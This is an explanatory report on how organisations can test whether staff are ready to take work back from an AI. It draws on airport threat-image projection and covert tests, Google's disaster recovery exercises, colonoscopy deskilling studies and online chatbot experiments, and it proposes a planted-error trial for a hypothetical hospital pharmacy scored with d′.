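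A screener who sees a threat presses a button. If the threat is an image planted by the software, the screener gets a hit and must inspect the bag again without the image. Failing to report a planted image in time counts as a miss. If the software planted nothing, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

The hit rate is the share of planted images that a screener finds. It does not reflect how many harmless bags the screener stops, so someone who reported a threat in every bag would score 100 per cent. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied 333 cabin-baggage screeners, whose alarm rates on bags without a planted image ranged from 0 to 19 per cent. Not all of these alarms were false, since a bag could have contained a real knife or a forbidden bottle of water.

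Screeners of hold baggage often work away from the passengers, so the software can show them complete images of bags that do not exist. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, half of these bags were harmless, so any alarm on one of them was false. A hospital could likewise plant unusual but correct prescriptions along with dangerous ones, so that pharmacists can't pass the test by stopping every prescription that looks odd.

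### How many images a fair score needs

When images are assigned at random, one screener may get ten easy ones and another ten hard ones. Reliability measures how much scores reflect real differences between people rather than this luck. Researchers estimate it by splitting each person's images into two halves and correlating the scores from each half. A correlation of 0 would mean the differences in scores were due entirely to chance.

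Hofer and Schwaninger compared screeners' scores on odd and even days. For cabin baggage, the correlation was 0.19 after one month and 0.33 after seven. For hold baggage, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16. The cabin images were so easy that most screeners scored near the maximum, which left few differences to measure. The hold images were harder, and each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag, so its difficulty did not change from one screener to the next.

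Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images each cabin screener had to inspect, on average, to reach a given reliability. Dividing that number by the airport's planting rate of 2.9 per cent gives the number of bags.

| Reliability | Planted images | Bags inspected | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | about 4,300 | Comparing groups, or a first indication |
| 0.8 | 214 | about 7,400 | Minimum for decisions such as compulsory retraining |
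| 0.9 | 481 | about 16,600 | Preferable for such decisions |

The standard formula for lengthening a test fits these results well. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, its new reliability is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Doubling 125 images to 250 raises reliability from 0.7 to 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. Each further gain of the same size needs more images than the last. The average screener saw 345 images in half a year, enough for a reliability of 0.8 but not 0.9.

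By the last half-year, screeners needed to see 189 images rather than 93 for their hit rates to reach a reliability of 0.7, because hit rates had risen and screeners differed less from one another. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent. A hospital that keeps planting the same 20 overdoses will likewise soon be testing whether its pharmacists remember them.

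Reliability measures how well a test can rank people, but before a handover a hospital mainly needs to know whether its staff are ready. If every pharmacist catches 99 of 100 planted overdoses, the whole team may be ready, even though the test can hardly distinguish between them and its reliability is close to zero.

### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and US security officers.

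Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably decline. A screener may look straight at a suspicious shape and decide it is probably a hairdryer. The average shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger ones.

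Frequent planted faults can therefore make people look better at catching faults than they will be in ordinary work. Suppose one prescription a month at the hypothetical hospital, out of about 30,000, contains an overdose that would kill. If testers plant 20 a day, pharmacists see lethal overdoses about 600 times as often as usual. A team that catches 95 per cent of them may catch a smaller share once the planting stops. The size of the drop is hard to predict, since Caruso and colleagues found few studies in which targets appeared in less than 1 per cent of images. The hospital could plant one overdose a day instead, but it would need more than three months to plant 100, and overdoses would still be about 30 times as common as usual.

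Airports partly solve this problem by planting images indefinitely, so test conditions match those of ordinary work in that respect. A hospital could do the same by planting errors at the same rate after the handover as before it.

Continuing to plant faults may keep staff alert only to the kinds planted. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. When the researchers planted extra examples of only one letter, and told the students afterwards whether they had found them, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In another experiment, which tracked eye movements, students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. By analogy, pharmacists who often meet planted overdoses of methotrexate may be no better at noticing an allergy.

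The participants were students looking at letters, so the result may not hold for professionals. An earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues also suggests that planted and real targets need not match exactly. They inserted a burst of images in which guns and knives were common, and detection of other guns and knives improved. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the improvement came with more false alarms. Becker's students raised hardly any. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. Having a second pharmacist check high-risk prescriptions, if a hospital can afford one, may protect patients more than planted errors would.

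### Testers with mock weapons

In a covert test, someone posing as a passenger tries to carry a mock bomb or a banned weapon through the checkpoint. In the most famous case, testers from the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general got past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported the result for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, and officials confirmed the figure to CNN. According to Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, the inspector general said the testers had no specialised training.

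Screeners at Buser's European airport passed 79 per cent of 1,184 covert tests. At that rate, the American officers would have stopped about 55 of the 70 testers, but they stopped three. However, the European analysis included only objects hidden in bags that went through the X-ray machine, while the American tests covered the whole checkpoint, where a scanner may fail to detect an object or an officer may search a passenger badly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the American failure rate of 95 per cent as a miss rate for baggage screeners, alongside laboratory results for visual search. That reads too much into the figure, because a covert test can fail without anyone misreading an X-ray.

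Even for bags alone, screeners' results on planted images can differ from their results in covert tests. Screeners at the European airport did better on the planted images, perhaps because some looked artificial. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90 per cent of planted images may not find 90 per cent of real threats.

Screeners who detected more of the planted images were still more likely to pass covert tests. A hit rate one standard deviation higher went with almost 50 per cent higher odds of passing, which would mean a pass rate of about 85 per cent rather than the average 79 per cent. Buser and colleagues used planted images from the six months before and the six months after each covert test, so they showed that the two results were correlated, but not that a score predicts later performance. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in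 one set of data and none in another.

Covert tests are also too few to grade individual screeners. In the European analysis, each screener had an average of two or three covert tests and more than 1,000 planted images. A hospital could use both methods. Software can plant many prescriptions with little effort, while an actor who brings a forged one to the counter tests whether staff ask the right questions and hand over the right box.

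Covert tests also become easier if staff know who the testers are. Zenko describes a comparison at 40 US airports, where screeners did worse against outside contractors than they had against testers sent by local TSA staff. Some airports had struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognise. Defense Daily reports that in an earlier case, a message on a TSA network gave details about the testers, including that they travelled as a couple. An official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the tests had been compromised.

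### Google's path from role-play to outages

Computer companies plant a different kind of fault, such as a dead server or a severed cable. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately cause failures to find out whether a system can withstand them. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, Google has run such a programme, Disaster Recovery Testing, since 2006, and it began with role-playing exercises.

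Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes how Google's disaster testing grew. At first, each team responsible for a major service wrote its own tests, which had to be safe and cause no disruption. Some were not very useful, but they got people used to taking part. Then Google took down the servers that stored its source code. Later it simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data centre near its headquarters and disconnecting the headquarters. By 2012 the company was shutting down several groups of servers and some offices without notice.

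The larger tests revealed problems that no single team could have found. When the data centre went down, some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but these failed when headquarters lost its connection. Other engineers, unable to log in, went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the cafés. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40.

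Google also deliberately keeps some experts and leaders out of the exercise. The Finnish accounting firm would have learned a lot from a week without its key user. In one Google test, staff at a data centre running on generators had to buy diesel without the usual approvers. They did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put a six-figure sum on his own credit card.

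These exercises have a different purpose from a readiness test. A good exercise exposes a weakness, according to *Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), a set of workshop notes on Google's programme. Testers therefore choose faults they expect to cause trouble, and the share a team handles well is a poor estimate of how it will do in an ordinary month. A hospital could use such exercises early to find what to fix. For the test that decides the handover, it would need to choose faults by a rule set in advance, with a mix similar to what the pharmacists will face.

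### Staging faults in a working pharmacy

Google's sequence and the airports' experience suggest how to plant faults in work that people depend on. In the pharmacy, a coordinator who does not check prescriptions would run the tests.

| Stage | What staff know | Fault | The coordinator stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk-through | Time and fault | The team explains what it would do if the allergy records were missing | A real emergency needs the team |
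| Announced drill | Time only | An overdose for a fictitious patient, on a quiet morning | The coordinator cannot locate the planted prescription |
| Unannounced fault | That tests will happen this month | One fault drawn from a large pool | Urgent drugs wait more than 20 minutes |
| Combined faults | That tests will happen this month | The allergy records fail, an overdose arrives and the senior pharmacist is away | Staff miss a real error that the test may have hidden |

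Each stop condition also applies at every later stage. The waiting time is only an example, but the hospital should set it in advance, like the readiness criteria.

A safe limit means the fault cannot hurt anyone even if every pharmacist misses it. Here, a colleague at the dispatch desk would hold a list of the fictitious patients and remove their drugs before the trolley leaves. Taking the allergy records offline is riskier because it affects real patients, so someone outside the test must check each prescription against a copy of the records.

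Someone must also be able to undo the fault quickly. At Google, engineers from several fields review each test, every test needs a plan for reversing it, and a command centre monitors all tests in progress. Google can exempt services that would certainly fail a test, but it counts them as having already failed. This rule would also be sensible for a pharmacy whose night shift cannot yet work without the allergy records. The coordinator would skip the test to protect patients and record the criterion as unmet.

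Planted faults should be unfamiliar, so that staff cannot pass by remembering earlier ones. People outside the pharmacy could write new faults each month from incidents at other hospitals, covering allergies, wrong patients and missing tests as well as overdoses. Google sometimes introduces corrupt data to see how long staff take to find it, according to Network Computing's *Google Vs. Zombies*. A pharmacy might similarly alter the recorded weight of a fictitious child, so that every dose calculated from it looks right until someone questions the weight.

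Staff should handle each fault separately before they face several at once. Otherwise, if they do badly, it will be unclear whether the pharmacists lack a skill or were overloaded. NRC examiners also combine malfunctions, but they do so in a reactor simulator, where a crew's failure endangers nobody.

Staff should know that tests will take place but not when. The coordinator, the dispatch desk and whoever can restore the records need the timetable, but the pharmacists' managers do not. Random timing also keeps staff from learning to expect faults at particular times, such as Tuesday mornings.

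### Harm to bystanders and trust between colleagues

One objection to planted faults is that an organisation should not create dangers to practise dealing with them. Planted X-ray images largely avoid this problem because no real weapon is involved. Careful planning reduces the danger of an exercise but does not remove it. Google's workshop rules forbade any effect on outside users, yet Krishnan acknowledges that the exercises caused accidental outages and some lost revenue.

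Krishnan replies that failures will happen anyway, and that people handle them better when the right experts are already standing by. For a pharmacy, this argument is persuasive when the dispatch desk can intercept the fault. It is much less persuasive when nobody can reverse the fault in time, and the hospital should test faults of that kind on a copy of its system. Krishnan warns that a copy may differ from the real system, which would make the test less realistic, but preventing a patient's death matters more than realism.

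Tests can also make it hard for people to tell what is real. A pharmacist who suspects a drill may not telephone the ward. Google's rules require staff to treat simulated emergencies as they would real ones, and give real emergencies priority. Buser and colleagues describe a subtler risk at airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the software indicates that it planted nothing. In the pharmacy, only the coordinator should be able to declare a prescription a test, and only after the pharmacist has finished handling it.

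The benefit also depends on someone fixing the weaknesses the tests reveal. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that TSA inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses for correction since 2015. By September 2018, the agency had formally resolved none of them through its process for doing so. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that after a later round of covert tests, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, who did not include TSA's leaders. Some secrecy is reasonable because details of a weakness can help an attacker, but the people who have to fix the weakness must be able to read about it.

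The other objection is that planted faults turn colleagues into opponents. Staff who feel trapped may warn one another, and testers who like the staff may want them to succeed. Telling staff that the tests exist helps. Screeners at the European airport knew that planted images measured their performance, and auditors discussed each covert test with the screeners involved. Krishnan stresses that Google tries to fix the error rather than reprimand a person for the failure of a complex system.

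A promise never to act on individual results would be harder to keep. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training below a threshold. On Buser's figures, a score from 50 images would be far too unreliable for such decisions. But if a pharmacist misses 40 of 100 planted overdoses, the hospital can't let that person check prescriptions alone. Before the trial, the hospital should tell staff that a poor result may lead to more training or other duties, and how many planted errors it will test them on before deciding.

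## Doctors and volunteers tested after AI help was removed

Several research groups have measured how well people work after an AI stops helping them. The doctors in these studies examined real patients, but their clinics changed in other ways during the same months. The volunteers did short online exercises, which are less like real work, but the researchers could assign AI help at random.

### Fewer growths found at four Polish clinics

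In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Late in 2021, four Polish clinics installed an AI that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, the tool was on some days and off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used the days without AI to test whether the doctors' own skills had changed. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after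 installation to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, so the doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. Given the sample size, the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before.

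Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and concentrated less without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when an AI was also looking for growths. In another, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The same could happen in the pharmacy trial in which the AI blocks dangerous prescriptions, because the pharmacists would expect support too.

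### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not check whether the pace had changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

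When they used AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI had weakened the doctors' skills, and that earlier trials may have overstated the tool's benefit by comparing it with similarly weakened doctors. A change in patients or workload would explain the figure equally well.

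The rate also fell unevenly. It dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, and the men's smaller drop could be chance. The two clinics with the highest starting rates fell furthest. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since a group that does unusually well in one quarter tends to do less well in the next, even if nothing else changes.

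In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) relays a more specific objection, that a genuine loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either the average number of adenomas per examination or the number of advanced ones. The average is weak support for this objection because it did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, roughly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, though the sample was too small to confirm it. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations. If the doctors did lose skill, they seem to have become worse mainly at finding the less dangerous growths.

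Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the study differently in a letter published under the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably marks growths, doctors may turn their attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe if the hospital preserves the skills it would need without the AI, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of work done with and without it. This advice is sensible for a hospital that keeps its AI, but a hospital about to give it up needs doctors who can find growths without help, which is the skill they have been neglecting, whatever else they have improved. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish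 whether the effect is real.

### A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss

The first results of a trial designed to answer this question came in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

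| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but almost all of the apparent lasting gain disappears once the researchers adjust for differences between the doctors. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase, so they lowered the group's rate less than they had before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, with a plausible range from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. That range includes a modest loss but excludes one of 31 per cent, the central estimate from Poland. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted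 different growths.

When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill once AI is removed. If so, the Norwegian result is the better guide to what happens when work returns to humans permanently. But nobody tested the Norwegian doctors without AI during the middle phase, so the trial cannot show whether their skill declined and recovered or never declined. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

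The less experienced doctors were still learning the job, and an average of about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last. What they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

Two other studies also found no harm. In one by Okumura and colleagues, as summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline over three years after the tool arrived. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved further, and the others did not change. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, though doctors can improve for many reasons in three years.

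Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found an advantage from training with AI. They compared three newly trained doctors who had learned with an AI and three who had not, using the first 1,000 examinations that each did without one. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, and the others in 30.3 per cent. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to spend about a minute longer on each inspection, perhaps because the tool's frequent alerts had taught them to look closely, but more than a third of the times were missing. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, the result is uncertain because each group had only three doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite rates ranging from 14 to 36 per cent among trainees, so one unusually good doctor could produce a five-point difference.

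### Fractions and reading after a chatbot disappeared

Chance differences between groups are less of a problem when researchers randomly assign hundreds of people. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each. One group practised on a series of problems with the chatbot GPT-5, and a control group practised without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems.

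| Task | People analysed | Solved: after AI / control | Skipped: after AI / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. As a result, the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group. This removed many of the weakest members of the control group but left similar people in the AI group.

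When the researchers repeated the experiment, they first gave everyone three easy problems to do alone and used the results to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded about 12 per cent of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, in case the sudden change on the screen was itself distracting. The gap between the groups shrank to six points. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was seven points, 78 against 85 per cent.

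In the reading experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts. The 13-point gap suggests that the effect extends beyond arithmetic, although the sample was much smaller.

The control group had just practised on a whole series of problems alone, while many people in the AI group had practised very little. The gap between the groups therefore reflects missed practice as well as any loss of ability. These experiments are closer to the case of Amy at the accounting firm, who had missed practice, than to that of Sue, who had lost a skill.

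### People who could continue but stop

Nobody in Liu's experiments lost money for a wrong answer, so people who skipped a problem were choosing not to try. In the first fractions experiment, the AI group's skip rate on the final problems was nine percentage points higher than the control group's, and its rate of wrong answers was eight points higher, so about half of the gap in correct answers came from giving up. The difference in skipping was also clear in the reading experiment, but in the improved fractions experiment it was small enough to be due to chance.

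Liu and colleagues propose two reasons, though the experiments tested neither. People who have watched an AI finish a task in seconds may find their own pace unbearably slow, and people who never struggle through a problem alone do not find out that they can.

Pharmacists have no skip button and have a licence and salary to protect, so they would probably give up less readily than paid volunteers. But they can phone the doctor about a prescription they could have judged themselves, leave it for the next shift, or approve it after a glance. If the hospital scores only the prescriptions its pharmacists finished, it will miss those they referred to a doctor or left for the next shift. It could also count the cases they pass on, time their work on difficult ones, and compare the beginning of a shift with the end. A pharmacist who refers three times as many prescriptions at five in the morning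 as at midnight may know how to check them but not be ready to do so all night.

The missing inspection times in the Polish study matter for the same reason. Without them, nobody can tell whether the doctors had become worse at recognising adenomas or had stopped looking sooner. More training might improve recognition, but shorter inspections could call for a minimum inspection time or a lighter workload.

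### Answers, hints and explanations

In the improved fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Those who had mainly asked for answers, 61 per cent of the group, solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group's 77 per cent. Those who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89 per cent.

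This comparison needs care. The 37 people who ignored the chatbot did better at fractions than people who never had one, and ignoring it can't have caused that. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the three easy problems had shown no significant difference between the groups. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less interested in the task from the start.

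*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared two forms of AI help in a randomised study of high-school mathematics. According to Liu and colleagues, students who practised with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and a version designed to guide them through the work reduced the harm but did not remove it. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used AI for their coursework showed a lasting disadvantage.

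In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had people learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Gan and Gan report that AI assistance could affect how well people learned the library, and that the outcome varied with how they interacted with the AI. Gan and Gan add that the study provides evidence about acquiring a skill and does not show how fast an established one decays.

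An organisation that plans to take a function back could look at its records of how staff used the AI. A pharmacist who regularly opened the AI's explanations and sometimes disagreed has had some practice in judging prescriptions, while one who accepted every verdict has had almost none. The records can help decide who should start training first, but they can't replace a test, because the pharmacists who opened the explanations may have been better to begin with.

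### Good scores with help, poor scores without it

In both fractions experiments, the AI group did better than the control group during practice and worse afterwards, so a manager who used the practice scores to pick the more capable group would have picked the wrong one.

Gan and Gan use a model to show how large such a reversal could be in an organisation. In their example, staff with a very good automated checker catch 99.3 per cent of errors while it works and 21.5 per cent when it first fails. With a less informative checker, they catch 86.8 per cent while it works and 75 per cent when it fails. The better the checker, the less the organisation gains from keeping its people in practice, so it stops paying for practice. These percentages follow from assumptions that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and a real team could lose much less. But the reasoning gives managers grounds to be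 suspicious of excellent results achieved with AI help.

In the same model, a weakened team could partly hide its weakness by raising more false alarms. If the staff flag 20 per cent of sound work as faulty instead of 5 per cent, their detection rate at the moment of failure rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent with no improvement in skill. Pharmacists who have lost confidence may also flag more sound work, and as with the baggage screeners, the hospital would notice only if it also counted false alarms.

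### Decades of reliance, and learning again

Liu's volunteers used AI for minutes, and the Polish and Norwegian doctors used it for months, but a hospital or tax office might rely on it for 20 years. The Polish doctors had built their skill over decades before the AI arrived, and someone hired after its arrival may have no such skill to lose or regain. The doctors also kept steering the camera and looking at the bowel wall themselves while the AI helped, whereas the pharmacists in the hypothetical hospital stopped checking most prescriptions. The clinical studies may therefore understate the effects of a long and complete transfer.

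Experience with older technologies suggests that using a machine for a task does not always weaken people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But those students were still being taught mathematics, and most workplaces do not keep teaching staff a task once a machine has taken it over. Margondai and colleagues also note that calculator users must still work out what to calculate, while generative AI can take over that step as well. They consider it an open question whether this changes the effect on users' skills.

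There is much less evidence on how quickly people relearn a skill. Liu and colleagues tested their volunteers immediately, so they do not know whether the disadvantage lasted even a few hours. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but it has no measurements from when a loss would have been greatest. The Finnish accountants needed about two years, though they had to rediscover the task as well as practise it. Gan and Gan conclude that the evidence they reviewed from medicine and aviation does not show how long training takes to restore an ability. To find out, researchers would have to test people's unaided performance before they start using AI, during the period when they use it, on the day they lose it and several times during the months of practice that follow.

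Until someone has done this for a comparable job, a hospital cannot tell from a poor result in the first week whether its pharmacists are unable to do the work or only out of practice. It can repeat the test with new cases after one month and after three months. If the team's score rises from 70 to 85 to 92 per cent, more practice is probably worth paying for. If it stays near 70, the hospital may need different training or different people.

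## Designing a shadow trial and calculating what a pass shows

Two proposals from 2026 describe ways to test whether an organisation's staff can work without an AI. One, written for chemical plants, is to switch the AI off for 72 hours and see how the operators cope. The other, by Gan and Gan, is to measure how well people tell faulty work from sound work without an automated checker. The hypothetical hospital can use parts of both in its trial, along with parts of the American rules for testing technicians who check drugs.

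### Three days without the AI

The chemical-plant proposal, posted on an online forum, would require a plant to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI and keep errors within agreed limits. Its author complains that safety plans often assume people will take over when the AI fails, although hardly anyone has watched them do it. The plant would record how long operators took to gain stable manual control, how many errors they made, and what share of the staff had ever taken part in such a drill.

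Under this proposal, an operator at the controls may switch the AI off as soon as a listed trigger occurs, such as failed sensors or a recommendation that contradicts the instruments. The shift supervisor decides how long it stays off. When the AI returns, it only shadows or advises the operators at first, so managers can see whether the staff still disagree with it and are right when they do.

In the author's invented exercise, a failure occurs at a distillation column that AI has helped to run for three years. The operators expect to stabilise it within half an hour but may need much longer. A junior operator realises that they have never run the column without the AI and have seen this done only in training slides. No plant has reported such a result.

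A time limit for taking control is a useful criterion for the pharmacy too. If pharmacists found every error but spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 prescriptions, they would need 167 hours of work a day. But 72 hours is too short to test readiness for a permanent return. A hospital that started on Tuesday morning would finish on Friday morning, before any weekend shift. A chemical plant also keeps its separate emergency shutdown systems running during the test, whereas in the pharmacy the AI itself was the safety check.

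### Telling skill from caution

Like the baggage screeners, pharmacists can catch more errors simply by stopping more prescriptions. Gan and Gan deal with this by using a standard measure called the sensitivity index, or *d′* ("d prime"), which takes account of both hits and false alarms:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty per cent is in the middle, so its *z* is 0. Five per cent is 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, and 90 per cent is about 1.28 above it. A team that catches half of all errors and wrongly stops 5 per cent of sound prescriptions therefore has a *d′* of 1.645. To catch 90 per cent of errors with the same false-alarm rate, it would need a *d′* of 2.926.

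Suppose one pharmacist catches 90 per cent of planted errors but stops 20 per cent of sound prescriptions, which gives a *d′* of 2.12. A colleague catches 80 per cent and stops 2 per cent of sound prescriptions, for a *d′* of 2.90. The colleague is better at telling faulty prescriptions from sound ones. If she were cautious enough to stop 20 per cent of sound prescriptions too, the formula predicts that she would catch about 98 per cent of the errors.

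The prediction assumes that every prescription gives the pharmacist some impression of danger, and that these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for sound prescriptions and one for dangerous ones. The index is the distance between the centres of the curves. Greater caution only moves the point at which the pharmacist stops a prescription.

This assumption fails if a pharmacist has never learned about a certain drug interaction, because the dangerous prescription then looks like any other. In a test with 50 obvious overdoses and 50 such interactions, the pharmacist might have a hit rate of 50 per cent, but could catch the interactions only by stopping nearly every prescription. The hospital should therefore calculate a separate score for each kind of error. Gan and Gan also recommend checking whether the curves are equally wide, and using a different index if they are not.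 Testers can check the widths by asking pharmacists how confident they are in each decision and comparing hits with false alarms at several levels of confidence.

The test also has to be large enough. With 100 planted errors and 100 sound prescriptions, the standard error of a *d′* of 1.645 is about 0.25. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the team's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent. Using 400 sound prescriptions instead of 100, which a hospital can easily supply, narrows the range to between 37 and 63 per cent.

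Gan and Gan square the index because, in their model, the squared values for independent sources of evidence can be added. In one illustration, the people score 2.71 and the checker 6.25, for a total of 8.96, which corresponds to catching 91.1 per cent of errors with 5 per cent false alarms. If a real team working with its AI scores less than this sum, people may be deferring to the AI, or the people and the AI may be relying on the same clues. Part of the shortfall may also come from the AI reporting only "pass" or "fail" and not how sure it is.

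The hospital should judge readiness for a permanent return by the pharmacists' unassisted score. It should also score the AI alone on the planted errors, because it will use the AI's log to find errors the pharmacists missed and needs to know how many the AI misses.

### How American pharmacies test their checkers

Some American states have let trained technicians check drugs that other technicians have packed. The Oregon Board of Pharmacy's *Permanent Administrative Order BP 36-2021* (2021) contains such a rule for hospitals, which the board repealed from October 2022. To qualify, a technician had to check 1,500 doses in five sessions and make no more than three errors, an accuracy of 99.8 per cent. A pharmacist planted at least three errors in each session, checked every dose afterwards and made sure no planted error left the pharmacy.

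Without planted errors, meeting that accuracy threshold would have shown little about a checker's ability. At Spencer Hospital, staff packed between 99.95 and 99.98 per cent of items correctly, so a checker who approved everything without looking would have exceeded 99.8 per cent. In Oregon's test, that checker would have missed at least 15 errors and failed.

In Wisconsin, trainees first practise on simulated errors, with at least two examples each of a wrong drug, a wrong strength and a wrong formulation, according to the state legislature. For the test, they check at least 500 real items over five or more days and must also reach 99.8 per cent accuracy, while a pharmacist audits every item. The rule does not require planted errors among the 500. If colleagues packed the items as accurately as the staff at Spencer Hospital, a trainee who approved everything would pass at least 97 times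 in 100.

Even Oregon's 15 planted errors were a small sample. The table below compares that minimum with the hypothetical hospital's criterion of catching 95 out of 100. It assumes that all planted errors are equally hard to catch and that the checker makes no other mistakes.

| Share of errors the checker catches in the long run | Chance of passing: 15 planted, 3 misses allowed | Chance of passing: 100 planted, 5 misses allowed |
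|---|---|---|
| 98% | over 99% | 98% |
| 95% | 99% | 62% |
| 90% | 94% | 6% |
| 80% | 65% | under 0.1% |

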